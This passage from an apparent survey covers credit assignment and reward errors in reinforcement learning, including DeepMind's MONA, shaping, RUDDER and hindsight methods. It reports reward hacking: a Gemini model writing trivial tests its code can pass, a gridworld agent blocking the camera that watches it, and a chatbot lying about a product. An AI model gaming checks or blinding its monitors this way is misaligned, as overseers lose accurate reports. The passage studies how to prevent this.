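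The paper's example is a gym membership, with $k = 1$. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. Going home is worth 0. Before buying, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$. After buying, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of handling this reversal, which can produce different behaviour from the same reward. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting all three would behave the same, because it is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

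Knowing exactly how someone discounts and handles reversals is still not enough to infer their reward from their choices. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward now and a reward one step later, and gives the later reward half weight. If the rewards are 3 now and 4 later, the value of waiting minus the value of not waiting is $4/2 - 3 = -1$. If they are 1 now and 0 later, the difference is also $0/2 - 1 = -1$. In the standard model of noisy choice, the probability of each option depends only on this difference, so the person takes the immediate reward equally often in both cases. But an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ should wait in the first case, because the later reward is worth 3.6 to it, and take the immediate reward in the second.

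Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in almost any environment where tasks always end within a fixed number of steps. Whatever the true reward, some other reward would produce identical behaviour in the demonstrator but have a different optimal policy for an agent with discount factor $\gamma$, unless $\gamma$ equals the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away, relative to an immediate one. Even then, the ambiguity occurs in some environments unless the demonstrator discounts exponentially over the whole task. More demonstrations in the same environment do not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. A particular algorithm may still pick the right reward, but the behaviour alone cannot rule out the wrong one.

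### Replacing the agent's planning with an overseer's forecast

Another approach is to shorten the agent's horizon to one step and leave the long-term planning to an overseer. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea as *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA. The agent is *myopic* because it is trained to maximize only its next reward, but that reward includes the overseer's forecast of what the action will lead to.

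Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which chooses actions to maximise

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j).$$

MONA instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the *approval*, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model. Knox and colleagues had already shown that an agent rewarded with the exact advantage needs to look only one step ahead. What MONA adds is a reason to prefer a one-step horizon when the reward is unreliable.

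MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent takes at least two steps that earn a high return together but not separately. The coffee robot's 60 steps of preparation are an example. With MONA, the later false deliveries no longer reinforce the first step of preparation, so the robot learns that step only if the overseer approves of it. The overseer can see why driving to the kitchen is useful, and so approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing each action, the agent still has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

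The researchers tested the idea by training Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming problems. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, and another language model rated whether they were valid and correct. In the second, it wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The rating instructions didn't require the tests to cover the whole problem. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

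With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then to write code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on the researchers' own tests. MONA led to lower measured reward but better code. Both methods used the same ratings, and the researchers repeated each run with ten random seeds.

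Suppose careful tests get a rating of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.85, and the code passes 60% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the rating, which gives 1.5 for careful tests and 1.85 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on the rating alone, so it favours careful tests.

This depends on careful tests getting at least a slightly better rating. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the model would not write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that the rating model probably rated more thorough tests somewhat higher despite its instructions, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If the ratings were equal, MONA would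 not favour either kind of test, and the result would depend on the model's existing tendencies. Lindner argues that a human overseer would also find trivial tests odd, even without recognising the exploit.

In a second experiment, on simulated loan applications, the model was supposed to ignore nationality. Its decisions came to depend on nationality under ordinary training but not under MONA.

### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

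Both language-model experiments had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small gridworld called *Camera Dropbox* to study longer plans. The agent has to push one box into a hole, which earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice.

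The researchers calculated approval from a policy that does the task properly, then varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. With exact approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the intended task, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, agents with horizons in an intermediate range did the task well without blocking the camera.

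Short and long horizons fail in different ways, so an intermediate horizon works best, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. At long horizons, however, their learner overfits, whereas this agent correctly maximises a reward that has a loophole. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the loophole, because it never appears in the dataset.

An intermediate horizon of this kind counts the rewards for the next $M$ steps and uses approval for everything after that. It cuts off later rewards completely, whereas a discount factor reduces their weight gradually. The agent can still learn a hack that fits within $M$ steps.

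*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried replacing exact approval with a learned estimate. The table compares the best result with neural-network agents from the data Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
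| MONA with the best learned approval, Heath's run | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval came from two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. This method requires examples of the hack, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when nobody can recognise one.

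The last row is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most results come from a single run. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance to push in two. Heath makes the same point and calls insufficient training the main problem. Longer training could make the agent more useful but could also bring back the hacking.

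To calculate exact approval, the researchers needed a policy that already did the task correctly. The near-perfect result with exact approval therefore shows that a one-step horizon can work when the forecasts are right, but not how to get such forecasts for a task nobody has solved.

### Should the overseer see the outcome?

Liang and colleagues found that chatbots gave better advice when feedback came after the customer learned how a purchase had turned out. Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking, even if each action is trained separately.

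One experiment tested outcome-based approval in a language-model task. After each first step by the agent, a frozen model completed the task, and the resulting score became the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later actions, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead, and the reward hacking returned. If an early step causes a falsely high score later, outcome-based approval rewards that step much as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

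Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main drawback or risk |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may make an action look more useful than it is |
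| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack and recommend it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation can earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

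They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and ranked the options by argument rather than experiment.

The two groups partly address different problems. A chatbot that misdescribes a television gets its high rating from a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot prevent this. They would rely on *scalable oversight*, methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge alone.

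Which approach is safer depends largely on whether the agent can influence the evidence. The chatbot in the shopping task could not change a television's features, but the agent in Camera Dropbox can block the camera that is supposed to observe the outcome. Hindsight helps with bad forecasts when the evidence is independent of the agent. If the agent can influence the evidence, a longer sequence of steps can give it more opportunities to interfere.

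### Objections to myopic training

Predicting how useful each step will be is often much harder than recognising a good result. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts initially thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this drawback in 2025 and advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They recommended improving monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

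A more theoretical objection is that a one-step horizon does not restrict what the agent can learn. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, one can define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The optimal Q-value for this reward is $M(s,a)$, so an agent that plans far ahead on $R$ has the same optimal policies as one that maximises $M$ one step at a time. If the approvals encourage a harmful plan, both agents follow it. An agent trained myopically may still think beyond the next step, because if approval depends on long-term consequences, it may have to work out those consequences to choose the action the overseer will approve of.

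The horizon alone therefore does not make MONA safe. Its protection comes from an overseer who approves of actions for reasons they understand. Filan asked Lindner about an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the overseer's own forecast could go wrong. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges each paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the imagined book contains persuasive pro-AI propaganda, the overseer may like it and reward the paragraph that leads to it. An overseer who cannot imagine the later paragraphs in such detail is harder to persuade, but also less able to reward good plans that depend on those details.

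MONA's developers list other limits. A model may still pursue a multi-step hack because of a tendency it already had, which MONA does not remove. MONA also does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each of its own tests and returned the expected answer, although a penalty for long code discouraged this. Lindner argues that such hacks are easier to catch because one step gives the agent less room to deceive an overseer. Catching them requires steps small enough to judge, and for a very capable system even one step might be too large.

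Errors in approval can also add up. If every approval is within $\epsilon$ of the action's optimal Q-value, the action with the highest approval is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one, so the total loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same bound applies when every reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ and the agent plans optimally on it. Since Q-values cover many steps, they are often larger than single rewards and harder to estimate, so this worst-case comparison does not favour approval. The argument for MONA therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes overseers make. Approval is safer if their mistakes about individual steps rarely combine into a harmful plan, but neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath used human overseers in their experiments.

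## Which remedies for delayed credit still work when the reward is inferred?

An agent that maximises an overseer's approval one step at a time has no delayed rewards, because the overseer's forecasts already cover the future. Without such forecasts, the agent has to work out which earlier actions led to a late reward. Researchers designed the standard methods for this assuming that the reward is correct. When the reward is an estimate, most of these methods still help the agent maximise it, even where it is wrong. Some also go wrong when the reward depends on events that the state does not record.

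### Learning from the outcome or from the next estimate

In *Monte Carlo* estimation, the agent finishes an episode and then moves the value of each state it visited towards the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. It moves the value towards the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state. Murphy writes the two updates as

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[G_t - V(s_t)], \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

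where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bracket in the second update is the *TD error*, $\delta_t$. An agent can also count the actual rewards for $n$ steps and use an estimate for the rest, which gives the $n$-step return $G_{t:t+n}$. The *λ-return* averages over all choices of $n$:

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_{t:t+n}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD learning, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Monte Carlo estimation.

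*Eligibility traces* have much the same effect without waiting for later rewards. Each state has a trace that rises when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. Every TD error changes the values of all states in proportion to their traces. When the coffee robot makes its first successful 50-step delivery, one-step TD learning changes only the value of the last state before the reward. With traces and $\gamma = 1$, the value of the first state also changes, by 0.6% as much at $\lambda = 0.9$ and by 61% as much at $\lambda = 0.99$.

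Eligibility traces give the most credit to the most recent actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes time as a reasonable but imperfect proxy for cause and effect. For example, the robot's last turn before the desk gets more credit than its decision to set off, even if any other turn would have worked as well.

All these methods can fail when the value estimates leave out relevant history. Suppose a reward machine correctly gives a robot a reward of 1 for a wanted cup of coffee and 0 for an unwanted one, and making a cup carries a penalty of 0.3. The value estimates depend only on the robot's position and whether it holds a cup. The robot can see whether someone is ordering when it decides whether to set off, but not afterwards, and half of its past trips followed an order. During the trip, the estimates average over both kinds of history,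 so delivering coffee looks worth 0.5 in every case. One-step TD learning carries this average back to the decision. Setting off then looks worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 with or without an order, so the robot always goes.

Monte Carlo estimation uses the actual outcome of each trip. It values setting off at 0.7 after an order and −0.3 without one, so the robot goes only when someone has ordered. A λ-return mixes the actual outcome with the averaged estimates, and over 50 steps the outcome gets a weight of $\lambda^{49}$ and the estimates get the rest. For setting off without an order, the estimate is 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.9$, which still has the wrong sign, and −0.11 at $\lambda = 0.99$, which has the right one.

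These numbers follow from the update rules, and Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the general problem. If two actions lead to situations that look the same but have different outcomes, a TD method that relies on its estimate for that situation cannot learn which action was better. Monte Carlo estimation corrects only the decisions that the robot makes while the order is still visible. Once the robot stands at the desk with a cup, whole-episode returns also average 0.5, because the input is the same whether or not anyone ordered.

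They also add variance. If each of the 50 steps adds a random reward of 0.2 or −0.2, say from people blocking the corridor, the total has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is more than the difference an order makes. The robot would need about 200 trips of each kind to reduce the standard error of each average to 0.1. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that longer delays make both problems worse. The number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay, and so can the number of states whose Monte Carlo estimates a delayed reward affects. The 50 trips the coffee robot needed with one-step TD learning were a best case, because it repeats one route and each update fully replaces the old estimate.

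These methods for handling delayed credit don't correct errors in the reward. If the reward is Markov and the agent has enough data, TD learning and Monte Carlo estimation both converge to a given policy's expected returns under whatever reward the agent receives. Averaging over more episodes removes random noise, but not the errors in a learned reward, which are usually the same each time the agent reaches a given state. If the learned reward is 0.02 too high in one state, an agent that spends 50 steps there gains as much from the error as it would from a delivery.

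A reward model that keeps learning during training adds another delay. After each update to the reward model, the value estimates still reflect the old rewards, and one-step TD learning carries the correction back one state at a time.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

An engineer who finds that an agent learns too slowly from a late reward can add smaller rewards along the way. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures of this type to bonuses of the wrong form. In the form they recommend, the engineer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and the agent receives the extra reward

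$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes, which means that each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. If the task never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the engineer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the hints change the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The same calculation from any other state gives

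$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

so the best actions stay the same. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) note, the ordering of policies by return stays the same too.

For the football agent, a potential of 0.1 for being in contact with the ball adds reward on each touch and subtracts it when the contact ends, so the agent gains nothing by touching the ball repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. An engineer who uses another form therefore needs to know something about the environment to rule that out.

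*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why a wrong hint is safe. It compares a Q-learning agent that receives the extra rewards with one that does not, but whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both agents make exactly the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if these depend only on differences between Q-values, as they do in nearly all common policies. The result extends to other TD methods and to eligibility traces. A potential is therefore a first guess about values, and the agent corrects a bad guess through experience.

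A bad guess can still slow the agent down. Wiewiora cites earlier findings that if the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective. A constant $c$ changes each extra reward by $-(1-\gamma)c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = -10$, this adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step that does not end the episode.

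### What a potential preserves when the reward is wrong

The telescoping proof holds for any reward, so shaping preserves the optimal policies of an inferred reward even when that reward is wrong. If the inferred reward in the three-state example makes it best to stay at the means, staying remains best under every potential, and a good potential might help the agent learn to stay sooner. This follows directly from the theorem, although Ng and colleagues did not study inferred rewards.

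The proof also shows that an inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward if the two differ only by a shaping term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the changes to a reward that leave a given task's optimal policies unchanged.

Adding a potential also cannot supply memory that the reward lacks. Suppose the coffee robot's reward is the same for wanted and unwanted cups, and an engineer adds a potential that depends on whether an order is outstanding. The shaping terms still telescope over the combined states of the environment and the order record, so they change the robot's return by an amount it cannot influence. The best policy is still to make coffee for everyone or for nobody. To change that, the engineer has to make the reward itself depend on the record.

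Murphy also describes a method that learns how much weight to give each hint by checking which weights improve performance on the original task. This can protect an agent from unhelpful hints of any form. But if the original reward is inferred, the method measures performance by that inferred reward, so it cannot detect the reward's errors.

### A value estimate as a potential and as a reward

Engineers often have a model that estimates how likely the agent is to succeed from its current state. Rewarding the agent with this estimate at every step can make it stay where the estimate is high, as in the three-state example. Shaping instead rewards the agent for increases in this estimate, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates.

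Suppose there is no discounting and delivering the cup earns a true reward of 1. The estimate for the coffee robot is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 once it is in the kitchen with a full cup that someone wants. If the estimate is used as a potential, the robot earns 0.4 by the time it has the cup, nothing for waiting, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the delivery, for a total of 0.5. If it waits until the episode ends instead, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts 0.9 and makes the total −0.5.

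The estimate does not have to be accurate. If it were 5 for the kitchen, the robot would earn 4.5 on the way there and lose 4 on delivery, and the total would still be 0.5. A robot still learning this might delay handing over the cup, but the best policy would not change.

This protection requires keeping the true reward at the end. If the engineer drops the delivery reward, trains only on changes in the estimate, and keeps final potentials at zero, every run earns −0.5 and the robot has nothing to learn from. If the model scores the final state instead, a run earns that score minus 0.5, so the robot learns to reach whichever final state the model scores highest. The estimate has then replaced the outcome reward, and any error in the final score changes the run's total by the same amount. A learned potential must also stay fixed between the robot's arrival in a state and its departure. If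 the model raises its estimate for the kitchen while the robot is there, the amount added on arrival no longer cancels the amount subtracted on departure.

### Splitting a final score into step rewards

*RUDDER* moves a late reward to earlier steps instead of adding hints to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM, a recurrent network, to read an episode and predict its final score after every step. Each step then earns the change in the prediction. At the end, the agent receives the difference between the actual score and the sum of these rewards. A coffee delivery with a score of 1 might look like this:

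| Event | Predicted score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Someone orders | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Robot makes coffee | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Robot delivers the cup | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Episode ends with a score of 1 | | 0.05 |

The rewards add up to the actual score in every episode, however bad the predictions are, so every policy keeps the same expected return and the optimal policies do not change. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for undiscounted tasks that end. In the ideal case, each reward is the difference between two consecutive Q-values. The rewards after it then have an expected sum of zero, so the agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward.

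A network without memory would serve this purpose badly because it would have to predict the score afresh from each state, and every small change in its error would become a spurious reward. An LSTM can store an event such as an order and keep its prediction steady until something else happens. Its errors at neighbouring steps also tend to be similar, so they largely cancel when consecutive predictions are subtracted.

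One experiment compared RUDDER directly with shaping. An agent on a 15-by-15 grid made 20 moves, but only the first two affected its reward. Going up and then right brought a reward of −50 at once and 150 at the end, while any other start brought 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better start significantly faster than three forms of potential-based shaping and two TD methods with eligibility traces. Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. RUDDER increased the final score of PPO, a standard algorithm, in 29 games and reduced it in 23, with three training runs per game. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method may not help when rewards come quickly, has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

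The final correction, in the last row of the coffee table, matters most when the predictions are wrong. Suppose the network raises its predicted score by 0.3 whenever the robot makes a cup. Ten cups would earn the robot 3 along the way, but if it delivers none and the actual score is 0, the correction subtracts the 3. If an engineer leaves out the correction, the agent trains on the predicted score and the proof no longer applies.

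RUDDER cannot fix a wrong score. If a chatbot that sells televisions is scored by customers' ratings right after the chat, falsely claiming that the cheapest model has 8K resolution raises its reward. RUDDER would then help it learn faster which sentences please customers who have not yet received their purchase. This is an inference from the method, because Arjona-Medina and colleagues used only true scores in their experiments.

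History dependence is less of a problem for the rewards than for the policy. The proof holds even when rewards depend on earlier events, and the LSTM can store the fact that someone ordered. But the proof compares only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, so the policy still needs its own record of the order.

### Return decomposition is reward inference

Many later methods drop the final correction and fit a reward for each state and action directly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, describe several of them. The simplest gives every step an equal share of the episode's score. Another looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sum matches the score $R_{\text{ep}}$ as closely as possible, by minimising the average of

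$$\Big(R_{\text{ep}}(\tau) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

over recorded episodes $\tau$. A third fits the score using only a random part of each episode, which is cheaper but less exact.

The squared-error formula is a way to learn a reward, and Early and colleagues trained their Markov baseline on much the same objective. Like comparisons of clips, the total does not show how much each step contributed. If every recorded success includes one cup made and one cup delivered, and every failure includes neither, a reward of 0.5 for each event fits perfectly, and so does a reward of 1 for making the cup and 0 for delivering it. Under either reward, a robot that makes ten cups and delivers none scores higher than one that makes and delivers a single cup.

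Lin and colleagues propose a middle way. They cut an episode after any number of steps $c$ and train a recurrent network $f$ so that its scores for the two parts add up to the score of the whole:

$$f(\text{first } c \text{ steps}) + f(\text{remaining steps}) \approx R_{\text{ep}}(\tau)$$

The network can use the order of events within each part, so the score of a part need not be a sum over its steps. The reward for a step is the average increase in $f$ when that step extends the episode so far. Lin and colleagues prove that the resulting Q-values differ from the true ones by roughly a function of the state alone, so the choice of action doesn't change. On simulated robots and mazes, their agents also learned faster and performed better than agents trained with earlier decomposition methods.

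The proof assumes that the true score is a sum of Markov rewards, which Lin and colleagues say holds in most cases. This assumption fails for the coffee robot if the state does not record the order. If the cut falls between the order and the delivery, neither part contains both events, so the two scores cannot distinguish an ordered cup from an unordered one, just as a reward based on only the last $K$ steps cannot. Even if the network retained the order across the cut, the step reward averages over all histories that reach a state, so with orders on half the trips, handing over a cup would again earn 0.5.

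Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, give up the assumption that a score is a plain sum of Markov rewards. They argue that people who judge a stretch of behaviour give extra weight to its most striking moments. Their model predicts the score of a segment as

$$\hat R(\tau) = \sum_t w_t(\tau)\,\hat r_t(\tau_{0:t})$$

where $\tau_{0:t}$ is the segment up to and including step $t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything that has happened so far in the segment, and the weight $w_t$ on the entire segment, including what comes later. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, computes both, and training minimises the squared difference from the observed score.

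The experiments used simulated robots whose scores arrived every 5 to 500 steps. A formula combined the hidden step rewards into each score. Two segments with the same plain sum show how the formulas differ:

| How the score combines step rewards | Rewards 1, 1, 4 | Rewards 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of squares | 18 | 12 |
| Square of the sum | 36 | 36 |
| Sum weighted towards the highest rewards (scaling parameter of 1) | 11.2 | 6 |

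Tang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier ones on scores of the last three kinds, and that its weights picked out the most important steps. This is good evidence that a learner need not assume the score is a plain sum of step rewards, but weaker evidence about memory, because the hidden step rewards depended only on the current state and action. History mattered only through how the formula combined those rewards, and no task had an early event that changed what a later action was worth.

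When the model labels steps for the agent, it also reads only a fixed number of past transitions, so an order from before that window is lost. The agent trains on these predicted rewards alone, and they need not add up to the observed score. The model's extra flexibility therefore lets it fit more kinds of judgment but does not restore RUDDER's guarantee.

### Asking which action made the outcome more likely

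*Hindsight credit assignment* starts from an outcome and estimates how relevant each earlier action was to it. Harutyunyan and colleagues define $h_k(a \mid s, y)$ as the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it was in state $y$ exactly $k$ steps later. They prove that

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,r_k\Big]$$

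where the expectation covers runs in which the agent follows its normal policy from state $s$.

Suppose the coffee robot turns left or right with equal probability, and 90% of the runs that reach the kitchen began with a left turn. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for right. A reward of 1 in the kitchen counts as 1.8 towards the value of turning left and 0.2 towards the value of turning right, whichever way the robot went on that run. If an action makes no difference to reaching a state, its ratio is 1, and the rewards there do not affect its advantage. Apart from ordinary discounting, the delay between the action and the reward does not reduce the credit.

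The agent learns the probabilities $h$ from its own runs by predicting its earlier action from the earlier and later states. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) points out that this turns credit assignment into ordinary supervised learning, but leaves open how to learn $h$ efficiently from limited data.

A later state may reveal too much about earlier actions. If the robot's state includes a log of its turns, the kitchen state shows with certainty which way it turned, so all the credit goes to that action. The method then reduces to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits each action with all the rewards that followed, including noise. This creates a trade-off for tasks that need memory, because recording more history in the state can make state-based hindsight less useful.

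Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, build on a 2023 method called COCOA, which predicts the earlier action from a later reward instead of a later state. COCOA still treats the reward that immediately follows an action as REINFORCE does. Their method, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to that reward as well:

$$Q_\pi(s_t,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a \mid s_t, r_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\,r_{t+k}\Big]$$

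The proof uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a later reward given an action equals the probability of the reward, multiplied by the probability of the action given the reward and divided by the probability of the action. With a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA's updates vary no more than COCOA's in one-step tasks and in tasks with a single reward at the end. In a two-action example, the variance was 0.11 for R-HCA and 5.99 for COCOA. But Ramesh and colleagues also construct a task in which COCOA's updates vary less.

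### Where hindsight helps

The main tests of R-HCA separate an important early action from its result by many irrelevant rewards. In the Umbrella task, only the first of 50 actions matters. The right choice gives a reward of 0.02 at the end and the wrong one gives −0.02, but every earlier step gives a random reward of either −0.08 or 0.12. These random rewards add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than 17 times the difference between the two final rewards. R-HCA learned the right choice faster than COCOA, and both did better than actor-critic methods, which train a policy using TD-style value estimates. Hindsight based on states did no better than the actor-critic methods.

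The second task varied the delay and the noise separately. The agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. When it froze after 4 of the 39 steps and the random rewards were 1.5 or −1.5, the actor-critic method failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. When the random rewards were 0.5 or −0.5, the actor-critic method was best at nearly every delay, so a long delay alone was not enough to make hindsight worthwhile.

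In Lunar Lander, where each action quickly brings informative rewards for speed, tilt and contact with the ground, all hindsight methods did much worse than the actor-critic method. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that when so many factors affect a reward, its size no longer shows which action was responsible.

This result is a concern for inferred rewards because a neural reward model gives a slightly different number to almost every state. That number could either hide the responsible action among many causes or identify the exact state, which would move the method back towards REINFORCE. R-HCA limits the problem by sorting rewards into 51 bins before making its predictions. The hindsight probabilities also change with the policy, so the model that predicts them has to keep learning, and a reward model that changes during training would give it a second moving target. Ramesh and colleagues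 tested only rewards that the environment supplied, so it is unclear how much these problems matter in practice.

Hindsight does not correct a wrong reward, because both formulas give the Q-values of whatever reward the agent receives. But when the reward depends on history, it matters whether hindsight is based on states or rewards. Suppose the coffee robot asks someone whether they want coffee half the time and stays silent the other half. Asking always produces an order, and the robot brings a cup in both cases. A correct reward with memory is 1 for an ordered cup and 0 for an unordered one. If the delivery state looks the same either way, hindsight based on states gives both actions a ratio of 1 and a value of 0.5. A reward of 1 occurs only after asking, so hindsight based on rewards gives asking a ratio of 2 and silence a ratio of 0. The values are then 1 and 0, which is correct.

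Ramesh and colleagues state their result for Markov decision processes. The step that uses Bayes' rule does not require a Markov reward, but the reward must reflect the order. If a reward model without memory gives every cup 0.5, the reward carries no information about whether the robot asked, and both actions again have a value of 0.5.

### The methods compared

Entries with an asterisk follow from the formulas and worked examples above. The others are published results or the methods' own definitions.

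| Method | What it assumes about the reward | If the reward is wrong | If the reward depends on history that the state omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD learning | Markov | learns the values of the wrong reward* | averages over histories, which also distorts earlier decisions |
| Eligibility traces and λ-returns | Markov, unless λ = 1 | learns the values of the wrong reward* | less distortion as λ approaches 1* |
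| Monte Carlo returns | available for the whole episode | learns the values of the wrong reward* | correct for decisions made while the event is visible, an average afterwards* |
| Potential-based shaping | the original reward stays in place | keeps the wrong reward's optimal policies* | adds no memory to the reward* |
| RUDDER | a score for the whole episode, no discounting | keeps the wrong score's optimal policies* | step rewards can reflect history, but the policy needs its own memory* |
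| Lin and colleagues | the score is a sum of Markov rewards | fits the wrong score and may add errors of its own* | step rewards average over histories* |
| Tang and colleagues | the score is a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards | fits the wrong score and may add errors of its own* | can represent history within its input, but the policy needs its own memory* |
| Hindsight based on states | Markov | learns the values of the wrong reward* | can miss an action's effect on the reward* |
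| R-HCA | Markov in the published proof | learns the values of the wrong reward, which also determines the hindsight ratios* | can credit the right action if the reward has memory* |

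## How is credit assigned in long tasks done by language models?

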